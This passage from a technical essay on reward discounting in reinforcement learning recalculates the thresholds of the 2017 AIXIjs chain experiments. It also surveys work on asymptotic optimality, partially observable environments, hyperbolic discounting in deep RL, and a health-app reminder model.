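Waiting also delays the large reward from five steps away to six, which costs

1,000 · (1/(1 + 5κ) − 1/(1 + 6κ)) = 1,000κ/((1 + 5κ)(1 + 6κ)).

The gain exceeds the loss when 24(1 + 5κ) > 1,000, which means κ must be above about 8.1. With seven moves, the condition is 28(1 + 6κ) > 1,000, so κ must be above about 5.8. Both thresholds are far above the reported 1.8 and above the highest value Lamont and colleagues tried.

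| κ | Set out now | One small reward, then set out | Small rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 |
| 3.0 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 |
| 10.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 |

An exact agent would therefore have set out at once at every κ in the experiment and earned 33,000 each time. At κ = 10 it procrastinates, making the same plan that Lamont and colleagues recorded at κ = 1.8.

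The plan of taking only small rewards is a bigger problem than the position of the threshold, because it is never optimal for this agent. However large κ is, the next step has less than six times the weight of the step six steps away. An agent that waits one step and then sets out gives up six later small rewards of 4, which are together worth less than a reward of 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 received at the same time as the large one. The large reward is 1,000, so the agent always plans to collect it. In S0, an exact agent therefore sets out when κ is below 8.1 and procrastinates at every κ above that, but it never plans to keep taking the small reward indefinitely.

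Lamont and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the hyperbolic agent was consistent at every κ except one. The formula predicts that an exact agent would be consistent throughout their range of κ. Hyperbolic discounting allows reversals in some environments, but in this one the large reward is big enough that the agent prefers to leave at once.

### Recalculating the power agent

The power agent weights the reward at step t by t^(−1.01). If it sets out at step 1, it receives the large reward at step 6, where the weight is 0.164. The search covers seven steps, so it includes only one small reward after the large one.

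| Plan at step 1 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Set out now | 1,000 × 0.164 + 4 × 0.140 | 164.3 |
| One small reward, then set out | 4 + 1,000 × 0.140 | 144.1 |
| Small rewards throughout | 4 × 2.573 | 10.3 |

The agent should start the chain at step 1 and start it again on every later visit to S0, because its discount weights fall more slowly over time. It should therefore earn 33,000 instead of 15,412. Seven moves wouldn't change the first decision, because the large reward would still be worth 140 at the start.

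An exact agent with this search depth takes even one small reward first only if β is above about 2.4, and it stays in S0 until about step 100 only if β is roughly 100. Under the printed formula, no β between 1 and 2.4 produces a short-sighted stage, although Lamont and colleagues state that other values of β would give the same stages with different timing.

The gradual transition is also unexpected. In the earlier example with β = 4, the exact agent switched once and then always advanced. The growing horizon gives it no reason to set out, return to S0 and stay there for a few steps. Such stays suggest that the search did not rank the two actions reliably.

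### What might have caused the differences

Search error could explain part of the pattern. ρUCT judges an action by the average over all the samples that begin with it, including those that turn back before reaching the large reward. Suppose that a share p of the samples that set out go straight to the large reward, and that the same share do so among the samples that take one small reward first. Ignoring the other small rewards, setting out has the higher average only if

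p > 4 / (value of the large reward now − its value after one step's delay).

An exact planner would always complete a trip it had chosen to make, so p would be 1. A search that is still exploring has a lower p, which makes the agent look less patient than it is.

| Discount | Large reward, setting out now | After one step's delay | Share needed | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.6 | 77.8 | 46.7 | 13% | advances |
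| g = 0.5 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 26% | changes between policies |
| g = 0.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 65% | small reward |
| κ = 1.6 | 111.1 | 94.3 | 24% | advances |
| κ = 1.8 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 26% | procrastinates |
| κ = 2.0 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 29% | small reward |

Both reported switches occur where the search needs to complete about a quarter of its trips, and the search settings were the same for both discounts. This is some evidence that the planner determined both thresholds. It may also be a coincidence, since the share should depend on the discount, because the search samples a reward worth 100 more often than one worth 31. The estimate is crude in any case. At g = 1.0 a delay does not reduce the reward's value, so by this estimate no share would be high enough for the agent to advance, but Lamont and colleagues report that it always did.

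The estimate can also account for the plan at κ = 1.8, which was to take one small reward and then leave. Valued from the present, another small reward one step later is worth only 1.4, while a further delay reduces the value of the trip by 11.2. Setting out then looks better if the search completes just 13% of its trips. But the threshold is also 13% at κ = 2.0, where the reported plan included no trip, so search error would have to increase sharply between 1.8 and 2.0 to produce that change.

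For the power agent with a search depth of seven, the same estimate shows the share needed to set out rising from 17% at step 1 to 44% at step 100, because the agent loses less and less by waiting. Search error of this kind would make the agent less likely to set out over time, which is the opposite of what Lamont and colleagues observed.

Another possible cause is a difference between the code and the printed formulas, and there is indirect evidence of one. Lamont and colleagues print the geometric weights as gᵗ, where t counts from the start of the run. With g = 0.6, the large reward would then be worth only 0.003 after 20 steps. The exploration bonus in their search is worth about 4 when the samples are evenly split, so the agent would have chosen almost at random. But it collected every possible large reward for 200 steps, so the code must have measured the delay from the present or rescaled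 the weights. Neither change affects an exact planner's choices, but a similar undocumented change to the other discounts could have a large effect.

A different exponent in the hyperbolic formula would explain some of the results. If β were between about 1.82 and 1.92 instead of 1, an exact agent would begin to procrastinate between κ = 1.6 and κ = 1.8, as reported. But it would still procrastinate at κ = 2.0 and above, so this explanation also doesn't account for the plans with no trip. The wrong exponent together with a search that missed the large reward at higher κ could produce the whole pattern, but the published text confirms neither.

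Lamont and colleagues ran the hyperbolic experiment on version 3911d73 of the code and warn that later versions may need different search settings to give the same results. An exact agent's behaviour depends only on the environment, the discount and the search depth. If the exploration constant or the number of samples had to change to keep the result, the search was affecting the agent's choices. The warning doesn't show how much, and the published text doesn't show whether search error, different code or both moved the thresholds.

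### Which findings survive

The qualitative findings are more reliable than the numbers. As g rises, a geometric agent goes from taking the small reward to always advancing, and its preferences don't cause it to revise its plans. A hyperbolic agent can procrastinate forever in this chain, for instance at κ = 10 with β = 1, or at κ = 1.8 with β = 2. A power agent can begin by taking small rewards and later become patient enough to set out, as it does at step 3 with β = 4. Lamont and colleagues aimed to demonstrate these effects, and exact planning confirms that a discount alone can cause each of them.

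The thresholds at g = 0.5 and κ = 1.8, and the change near step 100, are properties of the program as run in the 2017 experiment. They shouldn't be cited as the points at which an informed agent changes its policy. The same applies to the sequence in which the hyperbolic agent procrastinates at one value of κ and becomes plainly short-sighted at higher values, since the formula doesn't produce it at any κ.

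### Since 2017

A later copy of Aslanides's AIXIjs code adds an exploring agent called Inq and lists the commands for the experiments in *Strong Asymptotic Optimality in General Environments*. Those experiments compare Inq with two other learners in gridworlds, over 50 runs of 200 steps. They don't test how discounting affects an informed agent.

Work on unusual discounts has mostly moved to agents that learn. Fedus and colleagues built a deep reinforcement learning agent that acts on an approximately hyperbolic discount while still using standard learning methods. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study the problem of inferring such an agent's preferences from its behaviour, which several sets of preferences may explain. Theory for known environments has also continued, including work on the game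 between time steps in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*. In 2023, a doctoral project, *Non-Exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, still described the area as understudied and proposed to examine how such discounts affect learning, including among several agents.

No replication or correction of the 2017 results appears to have been published. Aslanides's code and its version history are public, so a replication could start from version 3911d73. Printing the discount weights at one step would show whether the program used the published formulas. Trying all 1,024 ten-step action sequences with those weights would then separate the discount's effect from search errors.

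## What the known-environment assumption leaves out

The exact results for the chain all assume that the agent knows about the large reward. Suppose instead that a learner knows everything about the chain except whether the last move pays 1,000 or nothing, and that it gives the reward a probability q. One full trip settles the question. If the reward exists, the learner keeps advancing, for a total value of 1,000g⁵/(1 − g⁶). If not, it has wasted six steps and takes small rewards from then on, worth 4g⁶/(1 − g). Under geometric discounting, it should leave S0 when

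q · 1,000g⁵/(1 − g⁶) + (1 − q) · 4g⁶/(1 − g) > 4/(1 − g).

| Probability q that the reward exists | Agent sets out if g is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (the informed agent) | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 |

With g = 0.5, the informed agent sets out and earns about 167 per step. A learner with the same discount and q = 0.1 stays in S0, earns 4 per step and never discovers the larger reward.

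Like AIμ, this learner becomes more willing to set out as g rises, and it keeps to its policy if its discount is time-consistent. AIμ's threshold doesn't apply to the learner, because the learner's threshold depends on its beliefs as well as its discount.

### Giving up on the better arm

In the earlier two-arm example, a single try revealed everything about the unknown arm. If rewards are random, a learner can also try the better arm, have bad luck and abandon it for good. Suppose the safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6, while the unknown arm gives 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and otherwise 0. The learner initially considers the two probabilities equally likely. Its discount factor is g = 0.8, so the weights of all later steps add up to 4 times the weight of the current one.

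The first try loses 0.1 on average, because the arm's expected reward is 0.5. Half the time it gives a reward of 1, which raises the probability of the good case to 0.8 and the expected reward to 0.68. Continuing with the arm then gains 0.08 × 4 = 0.32, or 0.16 averaged over both outcomes. This is more than the 0.1 lost, so the first try is worthwhile.

If the first try gives no reward, the probability of the good case falls to 0.2 and the other arm's expected reward to 0.32. A second try would sacrifice 0.28 in expected reward. Even if it showed for certain whether the good case holds, the expected gain would be only 0.2 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.16, so the learner returns to the safe arm and, as in the earlier example, stays there permanently. If the other arm is actually better, one learner in five gets stuck this way after its first try.

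Under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the later weights add up to t times the current one. Relative to the current weight, the loss from a try stays the same, but the possible gain grows with t. For a learner with the same beliefs at step 26, trying the arm again, and keeping it if it gives a reward twice in a row, is now better than never trying it again. This learner eventually makes another try, however unlucky its earlier ones were.

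Hutter's 2006 article states that a discount of this kind leads to self-optimising policies in bandit problems and in ergodic MDPs. A policy is self-optimising if its value approaches the informed agent's value, whichever environment in the class is true. Roughly, an MDP is ergodic if an agent can always get back to any state, as it can in the chain.

The underlying theorem dates from 2002, when Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that the Bayesian agent AIξ is self-optimising in any class of environments where some policy is. Call the amount by which a policy falls short of the informed agent its loss. AIξ maximises average value over the class, so its average loss is no greater than any other policy's. Its loss in a single environment ν, multiplied by that environment's weight w(ν), is at most its average loss.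 Therefore

loss of AIξ in ν ≤ (average loss of any other policy) / w(ν).

If another policy's losses shrink to zero in every environment, AIξ's losses do too. For example, if the other policy's weighted average loss across environments is 0.00001, AIξ loses at most 0.01 in an environment with a weight of 0.001. For discounted rewards in ergodic MDPs, such a policy exists if the effective horizon tends to infinity. Geometric discounting doesn't meet this condition.

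Hutter also points out that the real world isn't ergodic, since someone who loses an arm cannot get it back.

### What a learner can achieve in any computable environment

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask what a learner can achieve if its environment may be any deterministic computable one, ergodic or not. At each step they measure the gap between the learner's value and the best value achievable from the same history. They divide both values by the remaining discount weight Γₜ, since otherwise every gap would shrink to zero as Γₜ does.

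A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps over all steps so far tends to zero. A weakly optimal learner may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero. AIμ has no gap at any step under any time-consistent discount, so these questions do not arise for it.

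No deterministic policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount. For example, suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and g = 0.9. Taking "down" three times in a row loses about 0.14 in value compared with the best policy, so a strongly optimal learner must eventually stop doing it. Now consider a second environment that is the same except that three "downs" in a row after that time make every later "down" give a reward of 1. The learner's experience is the same in both environments, so it never discovers this reward. Its policy is then worth 0.5 in the second environment, while the best policy is worth about 0.73.

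Weak optimality allows occasional tests. Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal learner that has a list of all the candidate environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of random actions lasting about log t steps. These bursts take up about 100 of the first million steps. But they keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the learner will eventually try any short sequence of actions that shows its current candidate to be wrong.

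Nobody could run this learner, because finding the first candidate that fits isn't computable. No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, because an environment could contain a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions that the policy doesn't choose.

Under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4, but an unbroken run of "down" from some step t to step 2t might unlock a reward of 1. If the reward is there, starting the run is worth at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 for "up", because half the discount weight lies beyond step 2t. A learner therefore has to keep making such runs in case one works. But each run makes up half of the learner's steps by the time it ends. If the reward doesn't exist, the average gap between the optimal value and the learner's value is at least 1/64 at the end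 of every run, so it doesn't converge to zero.

The discount that lets the learner succeed in the bandit problem therefore rules out even the weaker guarantee in this larger class. In a bandit problem, one pull of an arm gives some information, and an agent with a long horizon loses little by trying it. In the larger class, the necessary test can be as long as the horizon, so an agent that looks further ahead can miss more and needs longer tests to find what it is missing. Lattimore and Hutter expect the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and the negative one to horizons that grow in proportion to age.

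The result for strong optimality changes if the learner can act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that Inq, the exploring agent in the later copy of the AIXIjs code, achieves strong optimality in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The probability that Inq explores shrinks to zero, but it still explores infinitely often, which no deterministic policy can do.

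Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. At each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). To complete an expedition of m steps, it has to choose that expedition at random m times in a row. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration fades out. The proof requires a bounded horizon, which means that for any small ε, a fixed number of steps always covers all but a share ε of the discount weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but power discounting does not.

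Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not, because it stops exploring in some environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to the choice of prior and suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one candidate environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling achieves weak optimality in all computable environments but not strong optimality.

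Learning to act optimally is easier when the class of possible environments is smaller. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that for any finite class of deterministic environments, an agent that acts on optimistic assumptions eventually acts optimally at every step. What a learner can achieve therefore depends on the class of environments, not only on the discount.

Even strong optimality is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's own position. A cleaning robot that explores a staircase and breaks at the bottom is acting optimally from then on, since AIμ could do no better with a broken robot. AIμ would have avoided the stairs, but strong optimality doesn't measure that difference. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this point about traps in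 general.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent can know all the rules of its environment and still not know which state it is in. Lamont and colleagues note that AIμ extends to such partially observable environments, but it may then act differently on two visits to the same state, or after two identical observations.

Suppose the cleaning robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to its charging dock and a reward of 10, and the other leads to a staircase and a reward of −20. Opening either door ends the task. The robot can also spend a step listening for the dock's hum, which gives no reward and points to the correct door 80% of the time. The robot knows all these numbers.

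A reading for one door cancels a reading for the other, so the robot's belief depends only on how many more readings favor one door than the other. A door with a lead of one is correct with probability 0.8, and opening it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. With a lead of two, the probability is 0.94 and opening the door is worth 8.24.

Suppose the robot has a lead of one and listens again. With probability 0.68 the lead grows to two. Otherwise it falls to zero, and the next reading restores a lead of one for one of the doors. If a lead of one is worth x, listening is worth

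g · (0.68 × 8.24 + 0.32 · g · x).

Setting both x and the whole expression to 4 gives g = 0.625. With a lower g, the robot opens a door after the first reading. With g = 0.9, it waits until one side leads by two readings. If its second reading is "left", it opens the left door if the first was also "left", but listens again if the first was "right". The action differs even though the dock's location and the latest observation are the same.

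The policy now assigns one action to each belief instead of each state, where a belief gives a probability to each possible state. If the agent knows the rules, Bayes' rule determines its next belief from its current belief, its action and the next observation. Beliefs therefore behave like the states of an MDP, and the earlier proof applies to them under the same conditions on the discount, the planner and ties. If the discount weights depend on the date, the action may depend on the agent's age as well as its belief.

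The same description fits a learner, because a Bayes mixture is equivalent to a known environment in which one candidate is picked at random at the start and the agent isn't told which. AIξ is the informed agent for this environment, and the identity of the candidate is part of the hidden state. Fedus and colleagues treat an unknown risk of termination this way, as a hidden variable drawn at the start of each episode. An experimenter could therefore describe a learner by listing one action for each combination of state and belief. The list would be of limited use, because a learner's beliefs seldom return to exactly the same values, so most combinations occur only once.

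### Experiments with agents that learn

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman recursion, in which a state's value is the expected reward plus g times the value of the next state. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) explains that this recursion suits only geometric discounting. Researchers who study hyperbolic discounting in a learning agent therefore have to change the learning method as well as the discounting, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a difference in behaviour.

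Fedus and colleagues built their hyperbolic agent by combining geometric discount functions. With κ = 1, for example, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + n) is the average of gⁿ over all g between 0 and 1. Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and acts on a weighted sum of those values. They added this method to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent, and scores improved on 14 of 19 games.

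The hyperbolic discount was probably not the reason, because a control agent did nearly as well with an ordinary geometric discount. It learned the same set of values but acted on only one of them. Fedus and colleagues conclude that predicting rewards over several horizons helps the network learn. They expect hyperbolic discounting itself to help when the risk of termination is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones. In a small test with both features, the average squared error of the value estimates was 0.002 with hyperbolic discounting and 0.566 with the best single discount factor, although that single factor was still enough to identify the correct path.

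The 2026 study by Moghimi and colleagues compares two agents that start with the same hyperbolic discount (κ = 0.05). Both learn values for ten discount factors. The time-inconsistent agent, which follows Fedus and colleagues' method, combines these values with the same weights at every step. The time-consistent agent multiplies each weight by its discount factor after every step, then rescales the weights. It also receives the time as an input. Millner and Heal's groups have to update their members' influence in the same way as this agent updates its weights.

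They trained the agents for 10 million steps on each of 50 Atari games, with three runs per game, and left out some especially hard games. They also tested a version of the inconsistent agent that received the time, and two agents that acted on a geometric discount.

| Compared with | Receives the time | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent agent | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
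| Inconsistent agent with time | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Geometric agent, g = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Agent with ten factors, acting on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of consistency, and its median gain is less than half that of the first. The last two rows can't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric, because neither geometric agent receives the time.

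Even the second row doesn't isolate consistency, because the two agents also differ in patience. The inconsistent agent always gives the next step about 0.952 times the weight of the current one. Under the exact hyperbolic formula, the consistent agent's ratio starts at 0.952 and reaches about 0.995 after 200 steps. The consistent agent is therefore more patient for most of a long game, and this alone could raise its scores, which are undiscounted sums of rewards. Testing a geometric agent that received the time and used a high discount factor would help separate the two explanations.

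A smaller experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. A simulated investor can pay for one goal in period 15 and another, twice as valuable, in period 30. A risk-neutral agent achieved the early goal in 44% of trials under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.05, and in 28% under geometric discounting with g = 0.99. The difference shows that more impatient agents choose the early goal more often. Moghimi and colleagues see a preference reversal, but the result doesn't depend on the hyperbolic shape. Rewards come at only two dates and the agent keeps its initial weights, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. The later goal has 0.70 times the weight of the earlier one under the hyperbolic discount and 0.86 times under the geometric one. A geometric agent with g of about 0.976 would also have a ratio of 0.70, and so the same best policy.

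The effect of a discount can also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. The hyperbolic discount, whose weights fall faster at first and more slowly later, led the risk-neutral agent in the earlier grid example from Moghimi and colleagues to a nearer target. Two risk-averse agents on the same grid switched to more distant targets. AIμ maximises expected discounted reward, so experiments with it cover only the risk-neutral case. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to agents that assign a utility to the whole history instead of adding up rewards. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly.

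Some learners have no separate model of the environment for an experimenter to hold fixed. The agent that Kim and Lee propose learns to directly predict its total reward up to the horizon, so changing the horizon changes what it learns to predict.

### Misjudging a person's discount

An experimenter chooses AIμ's discount and therefore knows it. An AI system that helps a person reach a goal has to model the person's discount, and it may get the form wrong. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such a system treats a hyperbolic discounter as a geometric one. One of their examples is a health app that decides when to remind someone why their physiotherapy is worth doing. In the model, a reminder makes the person temporarily more patient.

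Moore and colleagues propose a geometric model with a discount factor of 1/(1 + κ), the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away. A hyperbolic discounter's weights fall most steeply over the first step, and the geometric model applies that steepness to every step, so it never overestimates the person's patience. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a system with this model never fails to give a reminder that the person needs.

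The system may send unnecessary reminders, however. Suppose κ = 1, and the person can have a distraction worth 0.7 in two steps or the goal, worth 1, in three. The person values them at 0.7/3 = 0.23 and 1/4 = 0.25 and heads for the goal. The geometric model, with a factor of 0.5, gives them values of 0.175 and 0.125, so the system predicts that the person will choose the distraction and sends a reminder. An older approximation, with a factor of e^(−κ) = 0.37, predicts the distraction in more cases and so leads to more unnecessary reminders.

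The experiments used simulated people in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. When the system knew how actions led from state to state, the hyperbolic model did as well as a system that knew everything about the person. When the system had to learn this from experience, the geometric model with a factor of 1/(1 + κ) did better, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model still predicted their values more accurately, but its few mistakes led the system to withhold more of the reminders people needed. It also took far more computation, and drawing more samples to approximate the hyperbolic values didn't make it perform as well as the geometric model.

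An experiment with only known environments would therefore have favoured the wrong model for a system that has to learn. The comparison doesn't show that the shape of the discount was responsible, because the systems with a fixed geometric factor also assumed that a reminder would make the person completely patient, while the hyperbolic one used the true, smaller effect. Assuming a larger effect makes a system more likely to send reminders, and failing to send a necessary one was the more serious mistake.

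All the systems that used a hyperbolic model, or a fixed factor of 1/(1 + κ) or e^(−κ), also received the person's true κ. A real app would have to estimate it, perhaps with a questionnaire. Another version learned a geometric factor from the person's behaviour. It did worse than the fixed 1/(1 + κ), especially in early episodes, though the gap shrank when the goal was further away. Moore and colleagues also left out preference reversals, which they say would require people to replan along the way. This favours the geometric model, which cannot produce them.
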